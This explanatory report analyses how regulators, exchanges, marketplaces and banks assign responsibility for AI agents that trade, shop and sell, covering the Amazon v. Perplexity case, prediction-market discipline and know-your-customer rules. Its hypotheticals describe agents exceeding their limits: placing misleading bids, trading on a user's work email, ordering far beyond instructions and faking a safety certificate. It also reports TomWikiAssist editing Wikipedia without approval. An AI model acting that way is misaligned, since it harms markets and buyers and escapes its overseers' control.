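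Turning off the approval step might not help Robinhood, because the agent would then choose and execute trades without asking, which resembles managing the customer's money at its own discretion. A broker with unlimited discretion over an account normally has to register as an investment adviser and takes on an adviser's duties. Robinhood can reply that the discretion belongs to the customer's agent and that the customer can withdraw it at any time. Whether regulators accept this may depend on how much of the strategy came from the customer. A customer who wrote two pages of trading rules has a better claim to be the decision-maker than one who typed "make this money grow".

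Robinhood is also far better placed than its customers to prevent a breach. Suppose the agent it supplies learns that small misleading bids are profitable, and a thousand customers' agents start placing them. Robinhood sees the pattern across all those accounts, holds the logs, and can change the agent's tools or switch to another model for everyone at once. Each customer sees only that their own account is doing well, so a regulator that pursued customers one by one would be punishing the people who knew least about the breach.

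In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for several failures, one of which involved its "option account approval bots". Robinhood relied on these programs with little human oversight, and they approved customers who did not qualify for options trading. The case is only a partial precedent for trading agents, since the bots approved customers but did not place trades. But it suggests that FINRA would hold a broker responsible for the faults of a trading agent it runs.

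### What Congress and the regulators have said

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about the division of responsibility. Their letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026) does not name Robinhood but repeats its disclaimer almost word for word. The members asked 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of any of its duties. They also asked whether the SEC had given any platform formal approval or relief before agents began trading, and whether it had required limits on funding or order size. They requested answers by 31 July.

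Several of the members' questions concern the developers, including what liability an AI company bears when its model trades for retail investors and when it would have to register as a broker or adviser. Robinhood's terms and the rules for brokers largely leave these questions open. Yet if thousands of agents run on the same model, a fault in it could affect all of them, and the developer may be the only one able to correct it. The members also raised the possibility that agents trained on similar data will trade alike and make markets more volatile. They urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which the agency had withdrawn in June 2025.

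FINRA has concentrated on brokers' own use of AI. Its 2026 oversight report was its first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). *GenAI*, the report's section on AI, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used. A broker could keep these records for an agent it supplies, but not for an outside agent, whose records the customer and the AI company hold.

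The report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, has more detailed suggestions. Almazora listed narrow access to systems, detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and "no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems". If that last suggestion applied to the agents Robinhood supplies, it would rule out the product. FINRA seems to have meant agents that a firm's staff use, and its suggestions are not binding. But the reason to keep an agent away from trading systems is that it may go beyond its intended scope and compound its own errors, and those risks remain when a customer gives the instructions.

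The SEC has approached customers' agents through its general rules for brokers. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reported that brokers face new reviews under Regulation Best Interest and the anti-money-laundering rules over the following 12 months. Examiners could use either review to ask about agent accounts.

The CFTC, which also regulates most prediction markets, has two bodies that deal with new technology. Its Innovation Task Force, announced in March 2026, covers AI and autonomous systems as well as crypto and prediction markets. Its Innovation Advisory Committee includes the heads of Robinhood, Kalshi, Polymarket and CME Group. These executives know how agents reach their markets, but their companies would have to pay for any new duty to supervise those agents. LexBlog says both the SEC and the CFTC are building frameworks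 for governing AI, so the division of responsibility may change.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets sell event contracts, which are yes-or-no bets priced between $0 and $1. Robinhood said at the May launch that support for event contracts and futures would follow. It also has its own prediction-market exchange, Rothera. If the agents it supplies gained access to Rothera, Robinhood would operate the agents, pass on their orders and have a stake in the exchange that had to punish any breach.

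Prediction-market exchanges, like CME, claim jurisdiction over traders themselves. Under the March 2026 rulebook of Polymarket US (2026), a participant agrees to the rules by entering an order, and so do its authorised users and "responsible agents". The exchange can then investigate and discipline them, and the rules provide for hearings, appeals, and summary fines and suspensions. Some participants trade without a broker, so the exchange cannot rely on another firm to identify them or monitor their accounts.

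An AI agent does not fit the roles of participant, authorised user or responsible agent at Polymarket US. The exchange defines an authorised user as a natural person whom a participant has authorised to place orders. A participant must also be a person, which can mean a company or a trust but not software. "Responsible agents" appears to refer to people who represent a participant. No rule heading in that edition of the rulebook mentions AI or automated trading. If an AI agent sends an order with a customer's credentials, the exchange would most likely treat the order as the customer's own. It could then punish the customer, but this does not settle whether the customer was allowed to give the credentials to software.

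The rulebook covers only Polymarket's US exchange. For years the company's international market let people trade from a crypto wallet without proving who they were, so a ban there would apply to a wallet, which its owner could easily replace.

Kalshi, another exchange regulated by the CFTC, verifies customers' identities before they can trade. The most common worry on a prediction market is that a trader already knows the outcome or can influence it. Kalshi often can't tell this from a name, so it also has to consider where its customers work. Its contracts typically bar people such as employees of the organisation whose data will settle the bet, and in March 2026 it announced that it would block political candidates and athletes in advance from markets on their own campaigns and sports.

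Kalshi published two disciplinary cases in February 2026. An editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos. Kalshi's staff noticed that he was almost always right about unlikely outcomes, and then found out who employed him. Kalshi made him give up $5,397.58 in profits, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years. It also suspended a political candidate for five years and made him pay $2,246.36 for betting about $200 on his own candidacy. The CFTC's enforcement division publicised both cases and pointed out that it could prosecute such trading itself.

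Both men placed their own bets and knew what they were betting on. Suppose instead that the editor had given an AI agent access to his work email to manage his calendar, and separately told it to make money on Kalshi. The agent reads about an unreleased video and buys the right contract. The editor's name is on the account and his employer is easy to discover, so the identity checks work as well as before. But he may not know that the agent used the email, so he would have a better defence than the real editor if the charge depended on what he knew.

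Checks based on employment are weaker against this sort of trading. Some brokers require staff to disclose their prediction-market accounts and attest to their conduct, according to Almazora's account of the 2027 FINRA report. But an employee can honestly attest that they have not used inside information while their agent is using it. It might be better to ask which files and messages the agent can read, although an exchange would have trouble verifying the answer.

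Kalshi lets customers' programs trade through an API. It is unclear whether it has a rule specifically for AI agents. Without one, it would have to apply its ordinary rules to the account holder. It can fine or suspend the account holder by name, whether a person or a program chose the trade.

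## Online marketplaces and platforms: accounts, sellers and bots

An online marketplace can close a customer's account in seconds but usually cannot fine the customer. Its authority comes from the terms of service that users accept when they sign up and from its control of their accounts. The futures exchange CME also gets its authority over traders partly from their consent, but US law requires futures exchanges to enforce their rules, and a trader accused of breaking them can contest the charges at a hearing. No comparable law governs how a US retailer disciplines its customers.

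Amazon's seller agreement lets it suspend a seller immediately if it determines that the seller's activity might harm customers, other sellers or Amazon's legitimate interests. A suspended seller can appeal to Amazon itself. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more protection. It requires platforms to explain why they suspended an account, and all but the smallest to offer a free complaints procedure that does not rely on software alone.

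Closing accounts is an awkward way to block shopping agents, because the accounts belong to customers the marketplace wants to keep. Amazon has tried to exclude the agents while leaving their users' accounts open, which led to its lawsuit against Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine.

### What Amazon's terms require

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, the lawyer Kaba (2025) cited terms in the Conditions of Use that require agents to be open about what they are when they act in Amazon's store. Kaba also demanded that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents' activities there.

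Amazon sellers have had similar obligations since 4 March 2026, when an update to their agreement added "Agent" as a defined term, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. Their agents must identify themselves as automated, comply with a separate Agent Policy, and stop using Amazon's services on request. eBay went further in February 2026 and banned agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission.

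A browser normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short piece of text sent with each request. Any program can send a browser's string, so Amazon's rule depends on developers' honesty unless Amazon requires better proof, such as signed web requests.

### What Perplexity's agent did

Perplexity's first shopping service, "Buy with Pro", was easy to police. In November 2024 it ordered goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity held and managed, so Amazon could have closed those accounts without affecting any shopper's own. Kaba wrote that this broke the terms of Amazon Prime and could make returns difficult. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached a deal.

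Perplexity's Comet browser, released in 2025, uses the shopper's own account. The shopper logs in to Amazon and asks Comet's Assistant to find or buy something. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. All communication with Amazon goes through the shopper's computer. Perplexity said login details stay on that computer and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

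Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent. Kaba accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. In August 2025 Amazon introduced a security measure to keep the agent out, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Banning a piece of software may have little effect if the developer can get around the ban with an update.

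### The lawsuit

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Both laws punish unauthorised access to computers. Amazon argued that shoppers could not authorise Perplexity to enter a part of the site that Amazon had barred it from.

District Judge Maxine Chesney found this argument likely to succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. She wrote that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order would have barred Perplexity from password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. It never took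 effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the panel held that the word means a person. It described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The shopper was the person who used the tool to enter Amazon's site, so Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

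Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook defeated Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook's site with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The panel distinguished that case because Power's own systems caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook, whereas Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that, because the CFAA is a criminal law, Amazon's reading of it might make shoppers criminals for using an agent.

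The ruling is narrow. Cooley notes that a developer could still be liable under the CFAA if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers contacted the website directly. The panel also left open claims under contract and tort law. It made only a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances, so the district court could reach a different result on fuller evidence.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that "its own servers contradicted", as Constantin (2026) put it in *Amazon blocks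 Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The panel's reasoning depended on how the Assistant reaches Amazon, so the disputed statement could matter a great deal if it concerned that.

In December 2026, Perplexity was under no injunction, and the district court had not yet decided the case. Amazon's contract claim also faces a difficulty because, although shoppers accepted the Conditions of Use, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted them too or wrongly led shoppers to break them.

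A 2007 case offers some precedent for holding the supplier of a tool responsible. Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses the case in remarks published with McCarthy's post and asks whether the new ruling means Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win on other grounds.

### The shopper's permission and the shop's

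Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. The shopper may look at the page, compare prices and place an order, and it is hard to see why they may not have help. An agent that buys what the shopper asked for, with the shopper's money, takes nothing from Amazon that the shopper could not have taken. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the computer-crime laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

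Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. It says it cannot manage security risks from agents it cannot recognise, and Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal users' data. A simpler argument is that permission to use a service often isn't transferable. A gym member usually can't send a friend in their place, even if the friend used the same machines for the same hour.

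Amazon wants AI agents to identify themselves, and it also wants the power to exclude any agent it dislikes. The case for identification is much better. It seems a modest request, and it would let Amazon trace a fault to an agent's developer and slow down a misbehaving agent without blocking human shoppers. Exclusion is a larger power, and Amazon has commercial reasons to use it. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and an agent is unlikely to spend time looking at sponsored products. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a "Buy For Me" feature for buying from other brands.

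Developers who identify their agents make them easier for platforms to block. Perplexity would have had more reason to identify Comet if Amazon had promised to block agents only for stated reasons, such as security faults. A law could require agents to identify themselves and platforms to limit blocking in this way, but Amazon's terms include no such limit.

The shopper's permission is a good defense against a hacking claim, but a weak one if Amazon closes the shopper's account for breaking its terms. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Goldman points out that this leaves the users' legal position uncertain. Amazon might bring claims against them even though Perplexity escaped the CFAA claim.

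### Who was punished

Amazon first used a technical block to stop the agent, then sued its developer. Shoppers lost at most the use of the Assistant. CME takes nearly the opposite approach and disciplines the trader.

The order makes commercial sense. Amazon can easily identify a shopper from a delivery address and a payment card, and closing the shopper's account would take away their order history and Prime membership. But Amazon would lose a customer each time it did so. Perplexity is also easy to find and has a business to protect, and one injunction against it would have stopped Comet's agent for everyone.

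Suing the developer makes less sense when the shopper is at fault. Suppose a retailer allows two games consoles per household, and a shopper has an agent buy twenty by varying the delivery address. The developer may never have heard of the limit. The retailer should cancel the orders and suspend the shopper. If the shopper had asked for one console and the agent ordered twenty because of a bad update, suspending the shopper would be pointless. The two cases could look identical to the retailer. The shopper's instructions would distinguish them, but those are in the developer's records.

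In September 2026 Amazon blocked a second agent, Meta's Muse, a newly launched assistant that can complete purchases. Meta had declined Amazon's request to exclude Amazon's store. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block on 20 September. Muse's users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon could therefore penalise the customers too, but the only reported penalty was the block. Meta, as both developer and operator, lost access to one shop. According to TechSpot, Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

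Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements may be true, because Meta can store a password that its model never reads.

Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The fact that helped Perplexity most in the Ninth Circuit was that Perplexity's browser contacted Amazon through the shopper's computer, and Meta can't rely on that fact if Muse contacts Amazon directly from the cloud. The panel's reasoning leaves open the possibility that a developer's liability for hacking depends on which computer runs the browser. That would be odd, because the shopper gives the same instruction and receives the same parcel either way.

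### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has allowed automated editors for most of its history without much of this conflict. Under the English edition's bot policy, anyone who wants to run a bot must describe its task and get approval from a group of experienced volunteers, usually after a trial. The bot edits from a separate account, whose user page must prominently identify the operator. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage.

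An administrator can block a malfunctioning bot immediately without blocking the operator's account, so the operator can still explain and fix the fault. If the operator ignores complaints or runs the bot without approval, the community can act against the operator too. Amazon could not easily block Comet's agent without also blocking its user, because they shared one account.

The operator's name may be a pseudonym, and Wikipedia cannot fine anyone. Operators mainly risk their reputation among other volunteers, which a newcomer who runs an agent there for an afternoon does not have.

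In March 2026, 404 Media reported that Wikipedia's editors had blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been writing articles without bot approval. The agent then published complaints about the block on its own blog. The operator lost little from the block, because the agent could still run elsewhere. Approval also suits narrow tasks, such as fixing broken links, because volunteers can check a sample of the edits. They would find it much harder to approve an agent that chooses for itself what to improve.

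### Laws that identify sellers

Sellers on commercial marketplaces can't always remain pseudonymous. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to identify their "high-volume" sellers. A seller is high-volume if it makes at least 200 separate sales of new or unused goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, on one marketplace within 12 months. Only sales for which the marketplace processes the payment count.

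Within 10 days of crossing the threshold, a seller must provide bank details, a tax number, contact information, and a working email address and phone number. The marketplace then has 10 days to verify them. If a seller does not comply, the marketplace must send a notice and, if the seller does not answer within 10 days, suspend its future sales. Once a high-volume seller's annual revenue on the marketplace reaches $20,000, buyers are generally entitled to its name, address and contact details.

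The Act penalises marketplaces that neglect these duties. Temu, a shopping platform, agreed in September 2025 to pay $2 million in the first case the Federal Trade Commission brought under the Act. The alleged breaches included failing to give shoppers the required information about sellers.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to traders regardless of how much they sell. A marketplace must obtain a trader's contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade-register number before the trader can offer anything. The trader must also certify that it will sell only products that comply with EU law. The marketplace must make best efforts to check the information, for example against official databases, and must swiftly suspend a trader who fails to correct mistakes. Article 30 does not cover private individuals selling their own belongings, and it exempts most small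 marketplaces.

### A shop with nobody in it

Suppose a woman in Ohio registers a company, opens a seller account in its name, and leaves everything else to an AI agent. The agent finds a wholesaler, lists phone chargers at $40, and answers customers. It copies a safety certificate from another product's page, and some of the chargers overheat.

After 150 sales the company has taken $6,000, but INFORM does not apply until the company's 200th sale. The marketplace may then wait 10 days for the company's details and, if they don't arrive, another 10 after sending a notice. An agent operating around the clock could sell many more chargers in that time. Article 30 would have required the marketplace to collect the details before the first sale.

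Neither law requires the marketplace to find out who or what runs the account. The agent could answer emails sent to the verified address, and even phone calls. INFORM requires sellers to confirm their details at least once a year, which the agent could also do. If the woman lost interest or died, the account might keep passing its checks for some time. A company can also satisfy part of INFORM's identity check with an official document showing its business name and address, so the marketplace need not see any individual's passport.

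The duties to suspend also concern missing or false information, so a seller of dangerous chargers whose paperwork is in order does not trigger them. The marketplace would have to act under its own terms or under other laws on unsafe products. Amazon would have one more ground if the seller's agent had not identified itself as automated. Amazon can enforce this duty to disclose far more easily against a seller's agent than against a shopper's, because the seller has agreed to the rule and Amazon may be holding the seller's sales proceeds.

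Consumer law assigns responsibility more directly. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. The CMA compares an agent to an employee and holds the business responsible for what it does, even if another company designed or supplied it. The CMA also expects businesses to check that their agents comply with the law and to correct problems quickly. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on the airline's website was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares.

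So if the Ohio company sold its chargers to British shoppers, it could not blame the agent for the false certificate. The CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without first going to court. But it would be hard to collect the fine from an Ohio company with a few thousand dollars in sales. The shoppers' best hope of a refund might be any sales proceeds the marketplace had not yet paid to the company.

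## Know-your-customer and beneficial-ownership checks

The Ohio company that sold phone chargers needs a bank account to receive its money, and its bank has to ask more about the people behind it than the marketplace did. US banks, brokers and futures firms must identify each customer and, for a company, some of the people who own or run it. These checks help an investigator find whoever opened an account and make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. But they don't establish whether the customer has any money to lose, or who gives instructions to the software using the account.

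### How a bank or broker identifies a customer

The requirement comes from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and is meant to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. Any help it gives an exchange in finding spoofers is a by-product.

*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth, before opening an account. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number. Regulators intended the parallel rules for brokers and futures firms to have the same effect.

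The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens, so the customer may be able to use the account before the check is finished. The bank must reasonably believe it knows who the customer really is. It can look at a passport, a driver's licence or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records or a public database. Its procedures must cover what happens if verification fails, including when to close the account and when to report the customer to the authorities.

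A bank must keep a customer's name, address and identification number for five years after the account closes. It can discard its records of how it verified those details five years after making them. If a customer opened an account in 2020 and an agent misused it in 2027, the bank would still have the customer's name but might have discarded its record of which passport it checked.

### Owners and controllers of companies

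Until 2018, US financial firms had no general duty to find out which individuals owned or controlled a company that opened an account. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a rule from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), explained that this gap let criminals use the financial system anonymously. The rule requires a company to name each individual who owns at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it.

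If three people each own 24% of a small trading firm and a fourth owns 28%, only the fourth has to be named as an owner. If five people own 20% each, the firm names none of them as owners, and the bank learns only who manages it. A person's indirect stakes are added together. In an example in FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* (2026), a woman who owns 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another counts as a beneficial owner.

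The person who opens the account supplies these names and certifies that they are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank must verify the named people's identities, and a photocopy of an identity document may be enough. But it can take the company's word that they are the real owners unless it knows something that gives it reason to doubt this. FinCEN prohibits a company from naming a nominee, someone who stands in for the real owner, but makes the company responsible for telling the truth.

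### Where an AI agent fits

An AI agent can do much of what an account holder or manager does without counting as either under the identification rules.

| Role | Whom the US rules mean | Whether an AI agent can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The person who opens a new account, normally the named account holder | No, because software is not a person |
| Account holder | The person or company in whose name the account stands | No, though an agent may have sole use of the account |
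| Authorised trader | Someone whom the account holder allows to trade | In practice yes, but the rules on authority refer to persons |
| Beneficial owner through ownership | An individual with at least 25% of a company | No |
| Beneficial owner through control | An individual who runs the company | No, even if an agent makes all its decisions |

An AI agent does not become the customer by filling in an account application. The SEC's *Customer Identification Programs for Broker-Dealers* (2003) explains that the "customer" is the named account holder, regardless of who completes the paperwork. If the account is for a child or an informal club, the customer is the individual who opens it. A broker could reasonably treat an account in an agent's name the same way and identify the human who opened it.

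The agent most resembles an authorised trader. In 2002, the SEC and the Treasury proposed to count anyone with authority to trade in an account as a customer, so brokers would have had to verify those people's identities too. Brokerage firms and trade associations objected that this would be burdensome. The regulators dropped the idea, reasoning that it could draw effort away from higher-risk customers.

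Other rules partly fill this gap. FINRA's Rule 2090 requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to know the authority of each person acting for a customer. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires futures firms to keep a record of who controls an account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard, goes further and expects financial firms to identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and to verify that the customer authorised them.

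Identifying an agent's operator would be more useful than extending these rules to the agent itself, which has no date of birth or passport. If a customer pays a small software firm to run a trading agent, the firm has roughly the role of an authorised trader. A broker could check the firm like any other company, though the US identification rule doesn't require this.

Pooled accounts can also hide customers. If an intermediary is the named account holder, the broker does not have to identify the clients whose money is in the account. A software firm that traded for a thousand people through one such account might be the only customer its broker knew, although the firm would probably need to register with a regulator.

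### Registers of company owners

A register of owners would let a bank check a company's own account of who owns it. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act of January 2021. FinCEN's reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026).

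Courts blocked the rule nationwide for a time, and on 2 March 2025 the Treasury suspended enforcement against US citizens and domestic companies. An interim rule of 26 March exempted every domestic company, so the requirement covered only about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule issued on 11 August 2026 and effective three days later. The foreign companies still covered don't have to report owners who are US persons. Bisanz and colleagues add that FinCEN plans to delete the information it has already collected about Americans.

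The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), the exemption remains in force while the case continues, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data.

As of December 2026, the Ohio company therefore has no duty to report its owner to FinCEN, though its bank must still ask who the owner is. Financial firms previously had to identify a company's owners for every new account, but a FinCEN order of 13 February 2026 lets them do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when they have reason to doubt what they were told, or when their own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN has acknowledged that it must also revise the due diligence rule to fit the narrower register.

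The European Union is tightening its requirements through its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. The regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25% and also covers people who control a company by other means. The European Commission can lower the threshold to 15% for riskier types of company. Financial firms will have to update information on high-risk customers at least once a year and on other customers at least every five years. US banks have no such timetable for checking whether a company's owners have changed.

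EU countries also keep central registers of owners. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in November 2022 because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Newer rules give access to authorities, financial firms and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering.

The FATF strengthened its standard on company ownership in March 2022. Countries must make sure their authorities can quickly get accurate, current information on beneficial owners, through a register or an equally efficient system. The FATF raised its rating of the United States on this standard from non-compliant to largely compliant in March 2024, soon after companies began reporting to FinCEN. That rating seems unlikely to survive an exemption for nearly all of those companies.

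### What the checks miss

A customer who passes a broker's identity check in January can connect an AI agent in March and switch to another developer's agent in June without needing a new check. The US rule doesn't treat an existing account holder as a new "customer", provided the broker reasonably believes it knows who they are. Robinhood can therefore generally rely on the check it did when the customer opened their main account.

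Brokers must also monitor accounts for suspicious activity and understand the purpose of each customer relationship. An account that goes from two trades a month to two thousand a day should attract attention. Repeating the identity check would only reconfirm who holds the account, so the broker would need to ask whether software was trading and who controlled its instructions.

Suppose 300 people subscribe to the same trading agent. Each has a genuine account at one of several brokers and has passed an identity check. The agent's operator instructs all 300 copies to buy a thinly traded share that the operator already owns, then sells as the price rises. The brokers can name every account holder, but only the operator planned the manipulation. No broker had to identify the operator, unless the operator sold the shares through an account in their own name.

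Rented accounts have a similar weakness. Someone could pay a student $200 to open a brokerage account and hand over the login. The check succeeds because the student and the documents are real. An investigator could find the student easily, but the student may own very little and know nothing about the trades. People rented accounts long before AI agents existed, and the practice is risky for the person who lends their name to a stranger. But agents could make it more profitable, because one person could run hundreds of rented accounts without hiring anyone to trade in them.

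A crypto wallet may require no identity check. A wallet is essentially a cryptographic key, and an agent can generate one in less than a second. Checks usually begin when the wallet's owner deals with a company, such as an exchange that holds customers' coins. Regulators are extending these checks to the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists a proposed identification rule for issuers from July 2026. Such a rule might barely affect an agent that receives the tokens from another wallet and never deals with the issuer. The EU regulation similarly forbids crypto firms from offering anonymous accounts but lets people hold their own keys.

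### Buying a company without showing a passport

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone could buy an anonymous shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no business. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes how they sent more than 7,400 emails under false names to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. They posed as consultants and randomly varied the details, so that some of the supposed clients seemed harmless while others looked like corrupt officials or people who might finance terrorism.

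In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, meaning certified copies of identity documents. In 22% of all replies, the firm did not ask for any identity documents.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the international rules in an email did not make firms more likely to obey them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money to avoid the rules made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

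The researchers measured what firms wrote in emails, and some firms might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale. The experiment also predates many countries' ownership registers, so the figures could be quite different now. But the implications for AI agents don't depend much on the exact percentage, because a buyer needs only one careless firm and an agent can email thousands at almost no cost. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of requiring no documents, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one of ten replies required none.

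The new company would still need a bank or brokerage account, and a US bank would ask who owned and controlled it. The shell helps the buyer because the bank may rely on the company's answer. If a company is banned, the buyer can also replace it with a new shell while the people behind it stay hidden.

### Companies with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles in 2014 and 2015 that US law already lets software control a company with no human owners. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. His method has four main steps:

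1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company acts as the software decides.
3. The person transfers to the company whatever the software needs, such as money and computers.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

If the company applied for a bank account after the fourth step, the bank should turn it away because it could not complete the form honestly. FinCEN requires the name of one individual who controls the company, and expects this to be a senior official responsible for how it is run. A company run only by software has no such person. The lack of owners would not prevent it from opening an account, because the due diligence rule requires the name of each individual, "if any", who owns at least 25%, so a company may truthfully name nobody.

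The founder can avoid this problem by opening the account before withdrawing. The bank would then correctly record the founder as both owner and controller. It would have no duty to ask again unless it learned of the change or its risk procedures required a review. FinCEN's original reporting rule was better suited to this case because it required companies to report changes in their ownership within 30 days. The EU's five-year limit would also force a review eventually. An EU financial firm that finds no beneficial owner must record this and identify the company's senior managers instead.

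Critics doubt that a memberless company would be valid. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. He has also suggested avoiding the problem by having two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that Bayern had misread the uniform act and that courts would be unlikely to accept the arrangement. Scherer's view seems more plausible, at least for the simplest version, because legislators wrote these laws for companies with owners, and a judge would have little reason to protect a company that had deliberately got rid of them.

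There are practical obstacles too. The US tax authority generally requires a company to name an individual as its "responsible party" when it applies for a tax number. The company also has to pay state fees and keep someone available to receive legal papers. A founder could arrange all this before leaving, and software could pay the bills, but a lawsuit or a dispute with the bank might require a human to appear for the company.

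Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought these obstacles would not be enough. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Governments, especially in the United States, often cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they would not notice if one had no human in charge. If one country banned such companies, they could move to another, and governments that compete for registration fees have little reason to refuse them. LoPucki expected these companies to be most successful in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage.

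His most convincing argument is about detection, and FinCEN's exemption of domestic companies from its register has made it stronger. The argument also makes the dispute over validity less important to a bank or an exchange. If the owner of the Ohio company stops paying attention, the agent runs the business much as it would run a memberless company. But somebody still owns the Ohio company, and a court could order that person to act.

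### Privacy, cost and exclusion

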